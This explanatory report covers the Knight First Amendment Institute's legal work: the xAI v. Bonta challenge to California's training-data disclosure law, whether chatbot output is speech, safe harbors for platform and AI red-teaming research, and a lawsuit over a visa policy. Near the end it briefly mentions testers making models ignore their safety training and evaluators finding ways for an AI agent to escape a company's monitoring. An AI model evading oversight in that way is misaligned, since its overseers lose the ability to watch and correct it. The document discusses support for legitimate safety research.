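1. The law must concern commercial speech. Advertising is the standard example, but the Ninth Circuit has also included facts that help people decide about an actual or possible purchase.
2. The required statements must be "purely factual and uncontroversial".
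3. They must be reasonably related to a substantial government interest.
4. The duty must not be unjustified or unduly burdensome.

Most laws that get this far survive. Under the intermediate test, known as *Central Hudson*, the state must also show that its law directly advances the interest and demands no more than necessary. This gives a company much more room to challenge the law. For instance, it could concede that people should know something about training data but still argue that 12 topics are too many.

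Bernal was inclined to think AB 2013 would pass *Zauderer*, but he used *Central Hudson* because the Supreme Court has rarely applied *Zauderer* to anything except misleading advertisements. The Institute disagrees with that choice. It argues on its case page, *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), that relaxed review should cover any law that helps circulate accurate information about commercial products and services. Its brief also argues that AB 2013 meets the last two requirements, because the law advances the state's interest in informing users and does not appear to put an undue burden on xAI's speech.

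This position rests on the Institute's view that a few large companies decide what the public learns about how AI systems work and how they affect public debate. Stephany Kim, a legal fellow, said in an Institute statement that "the companies building these systems shouldn't also be the ones deciding" what people know about them. The Institute wants governments to have "substantial leeway" to pass transparency laws.

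This argument fits the Institute's long campaign for disclosure, but part of it fits the legal test poorly. The Institute says transparency helps people decide "as both consumers and citizens", while *Zauderer* protects laws about commerce. The more a state defends a disclosure law as good for democracy, the more easily a company can argue that the law is really about politics.

In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that made social media companies report on how they moderate hate speech, racism and misinformation. The court suggested that a state could make companies publish their existing policies, but this law made them address politically charged subjects in categories the state had chosen. xAI relies heavily on that decision, which Musk's social network X won. AB 2013 is easier to defend because a dataset's size or collection date isn't obviously political. Its requirement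 to explain how the data serve the system's purpose comes closest to compelling a judgment.

### xAI's best reply

xAI's strongest argument is that the summaries help its rivals more than its customers. Most people judge a chatbot by its answers. xAI says test results are more useful to them, and it already publishes such results in documents called model cards. A competitor, however, has the staff and the motive to learn from a list of sources. In its reply brief on appeal, xAI added that even a partial list could show rivals which data to collect.

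California answered that xAI had not identified any trade secret it would have to publish. The state's lawyers called the summaries "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). xAI has posted its own summary, which lists broad categories such as public internet data and third-party material.

But if a summary that general is enough to comply, it may not help people much in choosing a chatbot. If California requires more detail, the summaries become more useful, but xAI's complaint about trade secrets becomes more serious. The law does not specify how much detail it requires, and by January the state's attorney general had issued no guidance. This is less of a problem for California under *Zauderer*, which would require only that the law be reasonably related to informing consumers, than under *Central Hudson*,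 where the state might eventually have to prove that the summaries work.

Even if the court accepts the Institute's argument, AB 2013 could still be struck down on the trade-secret claim, because the Institute's brief covers only the First Amendment. xAI's lawyers complain that AB 2013 gives the company no way to mark anything as confidential. SB 53, California's law on AI safety disclosures, does let companies redact trade secrets.

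### The climate ruling and the November hearing

On 9 November 2026, nine days before it heard xAI's appeal, the Ninth Circuit ruled on two California climate disclosure laws. The first requires large companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) explains that the court allowed the requirement to report emissions from a company's own operations and the energy it buys. The disclosures counted as commercial speech because they were facts about the company that mattered to investors, and the requirement probably passed intermediate scrutiny. The court did not decide whether *Zauderer* applied.

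The part covering suppliers and customers probably failed because it concerned what other businesses did. The second law, on the financial risks of climate change, probably failed too. It required companies to predict future laws, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and to judge how climate change should affect their plans. The court regarded these predictions and judgments as opinions on a contested political subject and applied strict scrutiny.

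AB 2013 looks more like the part that survived. A developer knows which data it used and when, so it can describe them without predicting anything. xAI could answer that other people own much of the material, and that a developer may not know whether all of it is under copyright. But the developer chose to train on it, so the summary is mostly an account of its own work.

The ruling also suggests that California might win without the test the Institute wants, though it would need evidence. The court cited studies in which requiring companies to report their own emissions reduced those emissions by about 7 to 8 per cent. But according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the judges found too little in the record to support the state's argument that it was preventing misleading claims. Bernal's ruling mentions no comparable studies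 of whether people use training-data summaries.

The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. This question is also difficult for the Institute's side, because almost any fact about a product might interest some buyer. *Zauderer* limits the state mainly by ruling out controversial statements and undue burdens, and courts disagree about what both terms mean. The Ninth Circuit had not published a decision by 28 November, and developers still have to post their summaries.

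### What a win for xAI could do to other laws

The court's reasoning in the appeal matters more than whether AB 2013 survives. In Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, lawyers and campaigners worry that a broad ruling for xAI would threaten SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. If judges applied strict scrutiny to every required statement about a product, few disclosure laws of any kind would be safe. A ruling based only on trade secrets or vagueness would do less damage to other laws.

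Even intermediate scrutiny would encourage companies to sue, and each suit might suspend a law for months. Ben Rashkovich of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology worries about the cost and uncertainty. His group filed its own brief supporting California with 28 scholars and organisations. He and Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation both expect California to win, though MacKenzie compares the case to an unlikely but very damaging disaster.

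The safety laws may be more vulnerable to legal challenge than AB 2013, however xAI's case is decided. SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and explain how they assess and reduce risks. Some of that information is factual, such as whether a company ran a test, but some is closer to the predictions in the climate case, where the disclosure requirement failed. The Ninth Circuit has also blocked a law that made online services report on the risks they posed to children, partly because it required them to give opinions about harmful content.

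Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts about the product instead of judgments, and to avoid making companies adopt the government's view of a dispute. This is sensible legal advice, but a law limited to uncontroversial facts could leave out a company's honest opinion of how dangerous its model might be, which is often what the public most needs to know.

### Is a chatbot's output speech?

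*xAI v. Bonta* is about what a company must publish on its website. The Institute's argument for AB 2013 does not depend on whether the First Amendment also protects the words a chatbot produces.

One view is that the First Amendment protects developers because they choose the training data, write instructions and reward some kinds of answer over others, much as an editor shapes a newspaper. *Moody* partly supports this argument. But in her concurrence, Justice Amy Coney Barrett considered a platform that lets an AI tool decide for itself which posts are hateful, and asked whether a person with First Amendment rights would have made those choices. A chatbot's developer is often in a similar position, since nobody at the company sees a particular answer before the user does.

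Another view bases protection on the rights of users. Someone who drafts a speech or a cartoon with AI is expressing herself, and a law against doing so would restrict her much as a law against typewriters would. Users are also listeners, and Americans have a right to receive information. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The Court relied on the recipients' rights, so it did not need to decide whether the foreign senders had any. On this reasoning, the First Amendment could protect a chatbot's answers even if the chatbot has no rights and its developer did not intend to say anything through them.

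Opponents reply that speech needs a speaker, and that a chatbot has no opinion to express and its developer does not stand behind every sentence. They conclude that its output is a product like any other. Treating it that way would make it much easier to hold companies responsible for harm, but it would also make it easier for a government to forbid chatbots to discuss a war or criticise a president. That is a good reason not to accept this view without limits.

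A lawsuit against Character.AI, a company that offers chatbot companions, tested some of these arguments. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, who had grown attached to one of the company's chatbots, killed himself. The company invoked its users' right to receive speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let the company raise that right but was not prepared, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. The decision let the case continue but did not rule out First Amendment protection for chatbots.

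In its suit against the Department of War, Anthropic argues that the government punished it for its public position on how the military should use its models. A court can decide whether that was retaliation without deciding anything about chatbots, because companies plainly have a right to state their own views.

### AI and elections

How much harm AI-generated speech does also matters in court, because a state that restricts political speech must show that it has a serious problem to solve. In *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025), an essay the Institute published, Felix Simon and Sacha Altay argue that many fears about AI's effect on elections are exaggerated.

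Simon and Altay base their argument on earlier research about persuasion and the media. Generative AI makes falsehoods easier to produce, but there were already far more of them than anyone had time to read. A campaign still has to get people's attention, and most voters are hard to persuade. Messages tailored to individuals often do little better than a good general one. Simon and Altay also worry that focusing too much on AI distracts from older threats to elections, including politicians who lie and efforts to stop people voting.

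The essay reviews existing evidence, much of it about older technology, so it can't rule out effects that researchers have not yet been able to measure. It covers single messages more fully than long relationships with chatbots, the danger that worries Lazar and Cuéllar. A false recording released the night before a close vote could also matter, even if such recordings rarely change minds. The essay gives legislators a reason to ask for better evidence before they restrict political speech, but its conclusions could change, as the "yet" in its title suggests.

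## How does the Institute defend researchers who study platforms and AI?

Disclosure laws such as AB 2013 reveal only what companies report about themselves. Outside researchers have to check those reports and investigate what they omit, and they may lose their accounts or be sued for it. The Institute has tried to protect these researchers since 2018. It first asked Facebook to change its rules, then drafted a law, and in 2026 sued the federal government over a policy that threatens some of them with deportation.

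### The risks of studying a platform

Researchers can collect posts automatically, ask users to donate data through a browser extension, or set up research accounts to see how a platform treats different people. The project TheirTube, for example, used six YouTube accounts with different political leanings to compare the videos YouTube recommended to each.

Many platforms' terms of service forbid automated collection and research accounts, whatever the purpose. Researchers who ignore the ban risk suspension and a suit for breach of contract. They may also face criminal penalties under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law that covers access "without authorization." In 2021 the Supreme Court narrowed the law, holding that people who are allowed to see information don't violate it by using that information for a forbidden purpose. The Court asked whether the "gates" to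 the information were up or down, but it didn't decide whether a contract term can close a gate or only a technical barrier can.

The Institute represented Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy of New York University in a dispute with Facebook over Ad Observer, a browser extension they ran through which volunteers shared the advertisements they saw on Facebook. Their studies showed that Facebook's archive of political advertisements was missing tens of thousands of ads. In autumn 2020 Facebook demanded that they stop. They refused, and the company suspended their accounts, which also cut them off from the archive's data and from CrowdTangle, a Facebook tool for tracking popular posts.

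Data that companies choose to share are a poor substitute. Social Science One, a partnership between Facebook and academics, took almost two years to release its first data, and Facebook later admitted that the data contained major errors. When journalists used CrowdTangle for critical stories, Facebook broke up the team that ran it. The Institute supports laws that would make platforms share more, but it thinks researchers also need their own way to check what they receive.

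In July 2023, X, Elon Musk's social network, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which had published research on hate speech there in June. X alleged that the group had broken contract terms when it collected the data. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024, writing that it was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech". On its *Platform Research* page, the Institute welcomed the dismissal as a win for free speech. X appealed. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*, one appeal judge questioned X's claim for damages and another doubted that a nonprofit could be liable for publishing true information. The group was still defending itself in 2026, and a smaller one might have given up by then.

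### The safe harbor the Institute drafted

In August 2018 the Institute asked Facebook to add an exception to its terms for public-interest research. NFOIC, a coalition of open-government groups, quoted Jaffer at the time as saying, "Facebook should lift the restrictions that obstruct digital journalists and researchers." Facebook considered the request for months and then refused, saying it could not tell good-faith uses of the tools involved from bad ones.

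The Institute then turned to Congress. In January 2022 the Knight First Amendment Institute published *A Safe Harbor for Platform Research*, a policy paper by Alex Abdo and colleagues with a draft bill attached. The bill would block both civil claims and criminal charges against a project that met these conditions:

- It collects public information, including posts visible only after logging in, or details of advertisements and how advertisers targeted them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, could add other categories.
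- It uses automated collection, donated data or research accounts, and does not materially burden the platform's operation.
- Its purpose is to inform the public about a matter of public concern, and it uses the data for nothing else.
- It takes reasonable steps to protect users' privacy and to avoid misleading them with research accounts, and it gives no data to any government body.

The bill protects a project whatever the person's profession, so a student or hobbyist could rely on it as much as a professor could. Abdo and colleagues note that people without credentials do much useful work, and that "journalist" is very hard to define. They also don't want a platform or government deciding who counts as one.

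Protecting this research raises privacy concerns. Platforms have good reason to stop companies like Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that exploited Facebook users' data, and Clearview AI, which built a facial recognition business on photographs from the web. Abdo and colleagues reply that the purpose test would exclude such companies, and that the FTC would set rules on securing data and on publishing anything that identifies a private person without consent. American law already permits research on medical records under strict conditions, sometimes without the patient's agreement. Research can also expose privacy abuses by platforms. Academics discovered, for instance, that Facebook was using phone numbers people had supplied for account security to target advertisements at them.

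This is a good reply about what honest researchers do with data, but it doesn't fully answer the worry about leaks. A court would decide whether a project qualified only after the researcher had collected the data, and it could not undo a breach. The researcher would also have to spend money to prove compliance. The bill blocks lawsuits but not account bans, and platforms could keep their technical barriers and build new ones, so Facebook could apparently still have shut Edelson and McCoy out.

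Senators Chris Coons, Rob Portman and Amy Klobuchar copied the proposal almost word for word into their draft Platform Accountability and Transparency Act. The version that senators introduced in the 2021–22 Congress also included a research safe harbor, but the bill did not become law. The European Union has gone further on data access, with a Digital Services Act that requires certain platforms to share data with vetted researchers. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X $140 million, partly for failing to provide that access.

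### From platforms to AI models

Outside researchers test AI models by "red teaming", or trying to make a system misbehave to find its flaws. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) applied the Institute's idea to this work. Narayanan was also among the 23 researchers who signed the proposal. The signers saw AI companies repeating the history of social media with even more control, because people usually need an account to use a leading model and nobody else can see the answers it gives them.

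The companies' terms banned much of what testers do, such as getting a model to produce hate speech or ignore its safety training. Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. One was the artist Reid Southen, who showed that Midjourney's image generator reproduced copyrighted work. The company suspended him repeatedly without warning, and lost subscriptions can soon add up to hundreds of dollars. Longpre and colleagues base their wider account of the problem on informal conversations among peers, and they admit that this leaves out anyone the risks had deterred from starting.

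"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposed two voluntary protections. Under the legal safe harbor, a company would promise not to sue anyone who tests its systems in good faith. Testers would have to report flaws promptly, usually keep the details confidential for up to 90 days, and leave other people's data alone. The company could not be the sole judge of good faith, a power that Meta and Anthropic reserved for themselves at the time. The promise would not prevent prosecution, so testers could still be charged for producing images that are illegal to make for any reason.

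The technical safe harbor addresses the account bans that the Institute's bill did not cover. One option is for universities or nonprofits to approve researchers in advance and give them access keys that the company can trace. The approving body would be responsible for any misuse. The other option is to let researchers appeal a suspension, ideally to independent reviewers, with published criteria and reasons for each decision.

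Companies worry that attackers will pose as researchers. Longpre and colleagues answer that the protection depends on what people did, so someone who breaks the rules or the law gets none. That works for lawsuits, which come afterwards, but less well for account bans, because a company watching someone extract instructions for an attack has to decide immediately whether to stop it. Approving researchers in advance is safer but brings back gatekeepers, and Longpre and colleagues concede that companies might pick only a few partners and leave out their critics. This problem has grown since 2024, because models can now break into real computer systems.

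OpenAI responded to an early draft by extending its safe harbor for security research to "academic model safety research", but didn't make entirely clear what that covered. In 2025 Longpre and a larger group, including the Institute's policy director, Nadine Farid Johnson, published *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. It proposes a standard form for reporting AI flaws, company programmes that accept such reports and protect the people who send them, and a shared system for passing each report to everyone it affects. Sharing reports matters because a trick that defeats one company's model often works on other companies' models too.

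In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff of the evaluator METR had access much like that of Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers assessments by METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

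Assessors with this kind of access can find things that ordinary users can't. METR reported in October 2026 that two researchers, after three weeks of testing inside OpenAI, had found several ways for an AI agent to escape the company's monitoring. But the companies choose the assessors and agree on what they may examine. These arrangements don't protect an artist who suspects that a model copies her work, but a safe harbor would, even if no company had invited her. The public needs both, since an outsider with a safe harbor still can't see a company's internal systems.

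### The suit over the visa policy

Facebook's demand to Edelson and McCoy led researchers to form the Coalition for Independent Technology Research in 2022. It has nearly 500 members in 47 countries, including 30 to 40 noncitizens living in the United States. In 2026 the Institute began representing the Coalition in a case against the government.

On 28 May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced visa restrictions on foreigners "complicit in censoring Americans". He first used the policy against judges of Brazil's Supreme Court, one of whom had ordered X to shut down there. In December the State Department reportedly told consular officers to search visa applicants' CVs and LinkedIn profiles for work in fact-checking, content moderation, legal compliance, or trust and safety, the work of protecting a platform's users. Carrie DeCell, the Institute lawyer who later argued the case, called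 the policy "incoherent and unconstitutional" (quoted in Bond, 2025).

After the European Commission fined X that month, Under Secretary of State Sarah Rogers sent Rubio a memo on how to respond. She recommended that he declare two permanent residents deportable, including Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate. One of her reasons was that Ahmed had backed a petition asking the Commission to secure researchers' access to platform data. The Institute has campaigned for such access for years.

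On 23 December the State Department announced sanctions against Ahmed and four Europeans:

- Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had overseen digital regulation
- Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index, which rates the risk that news sites spread disinformation
- Josephine Ballon and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg of HateAid, a German group that helps victims of online abuse

Rubio said he was ready to add others if they "do not reverse course". Two days later a judge temporarily barred the government from arresting Ahmed.

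The Institute and Protect Democracy, another nonprofit, sued on 9 March 2026, with Jaffer among the lawyers. Coalition for Independent Technology Research's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) argues that the policy violates the First Amendment by punishing people who favour stricter moderation and by interfering with Americans' right to hear from them. It cites *Moody* for the principle that the government has no legitimate interest in dictating what private companies publish. It also argues that "complicit in censoring Americans" is too vague to satisfy the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process, especially as only governments can violate the First Amendment by censoring anyone.

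The third claim is that Rubio exceeded his powers and acted arbitrarily. Immigration law generally forbids excluding people for speech that would be lawful in the United States. The Secretary of State can make an exception by personally finding that a compelling foreign policy interest requires it, but must then notify certain committees of Congress. The coalition alleges that Rubio did not notify them in time.

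The complaint describes five members anonymously. A university research director moved from studying content moderation to topics that seemed politically safer and stopped travelling abroad. A professor held no public events to promote a new book on disinformation. The head of a nonprofit that studies extremism had their name removed from the coalition's website. The coalition stopped holding in-person events in the United States and budgeted for two annual summits in 2026, one on each side of the border, at an extra cost of tens of thousands of dollars. According to an opinion piece in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), AI researchers now also worry about the immigration consequences of publishing their work. These accounts come from the coalition's side and don't establish how common such fears are, but several describe specific decisions, such as cancelling a trip.

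The government replied that it was deterring foreign censorship. According to Poynter (2026), the government's lawyer argued at a hearing on 13 May that the people targeted worked for or with foreign governments, so the policy punished their conduct rather than their speech. Poynter owns a fact-checking network that filed a brief supporting the coalition. The government also argued that the coalition could not sue because it had suffered no injury, according to Law360's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio et al* (2026).

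The argument about foreign governments is strongest for Breton, who as a commissioner wrote to Musk before Musk interviewed Trump on X, reminding him of the platform's legal duties. It has some force for HateAid, which is an official "trusted flagger" of illegal posts under EU law. It is much weaker for Ahmed, because the State Department also faulted him for a report on who spreads anti-vaccine claims. The reported instructions to consular officers were broader still and covered whole occupations, including employees of American companies.

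Chief Judge James Boasberg suspended the policy on 14 July 2026 while the case continues. According to the Institute's *Trump Cannot Use Immigration Law to Silence Technology Researchers*, written by two of its former legal externs, he accepted that the government may have a legitimate interest in keeping out foreign officials who censor Americans. But he found that the policy probably violated the First Amendment because it reaches well beyond officials and "presses its enforcement thumb against one side of the scale". He also found that the harm to the coalition was concrete enough for it to sue.

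The stay protects everyone whose work the policy covers, whether or not they belong to the coalition, according to the immigration law firm Fragomen. It does not stop officials from reviewing visa applicants' social media accounts, which they do under separate rules.

The two sides soon disagreed about what the order covered, and in August the coalition asked the court to clarify it. The docket on the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* page shows that the court granted part of the request on 1 October and asked for more argument on the rest. On 4 November it ruled for the coalition again, holding that the stay also covers the disputed "paragraph 8". The court has not yet made a final decision on whether the policy is lawful.
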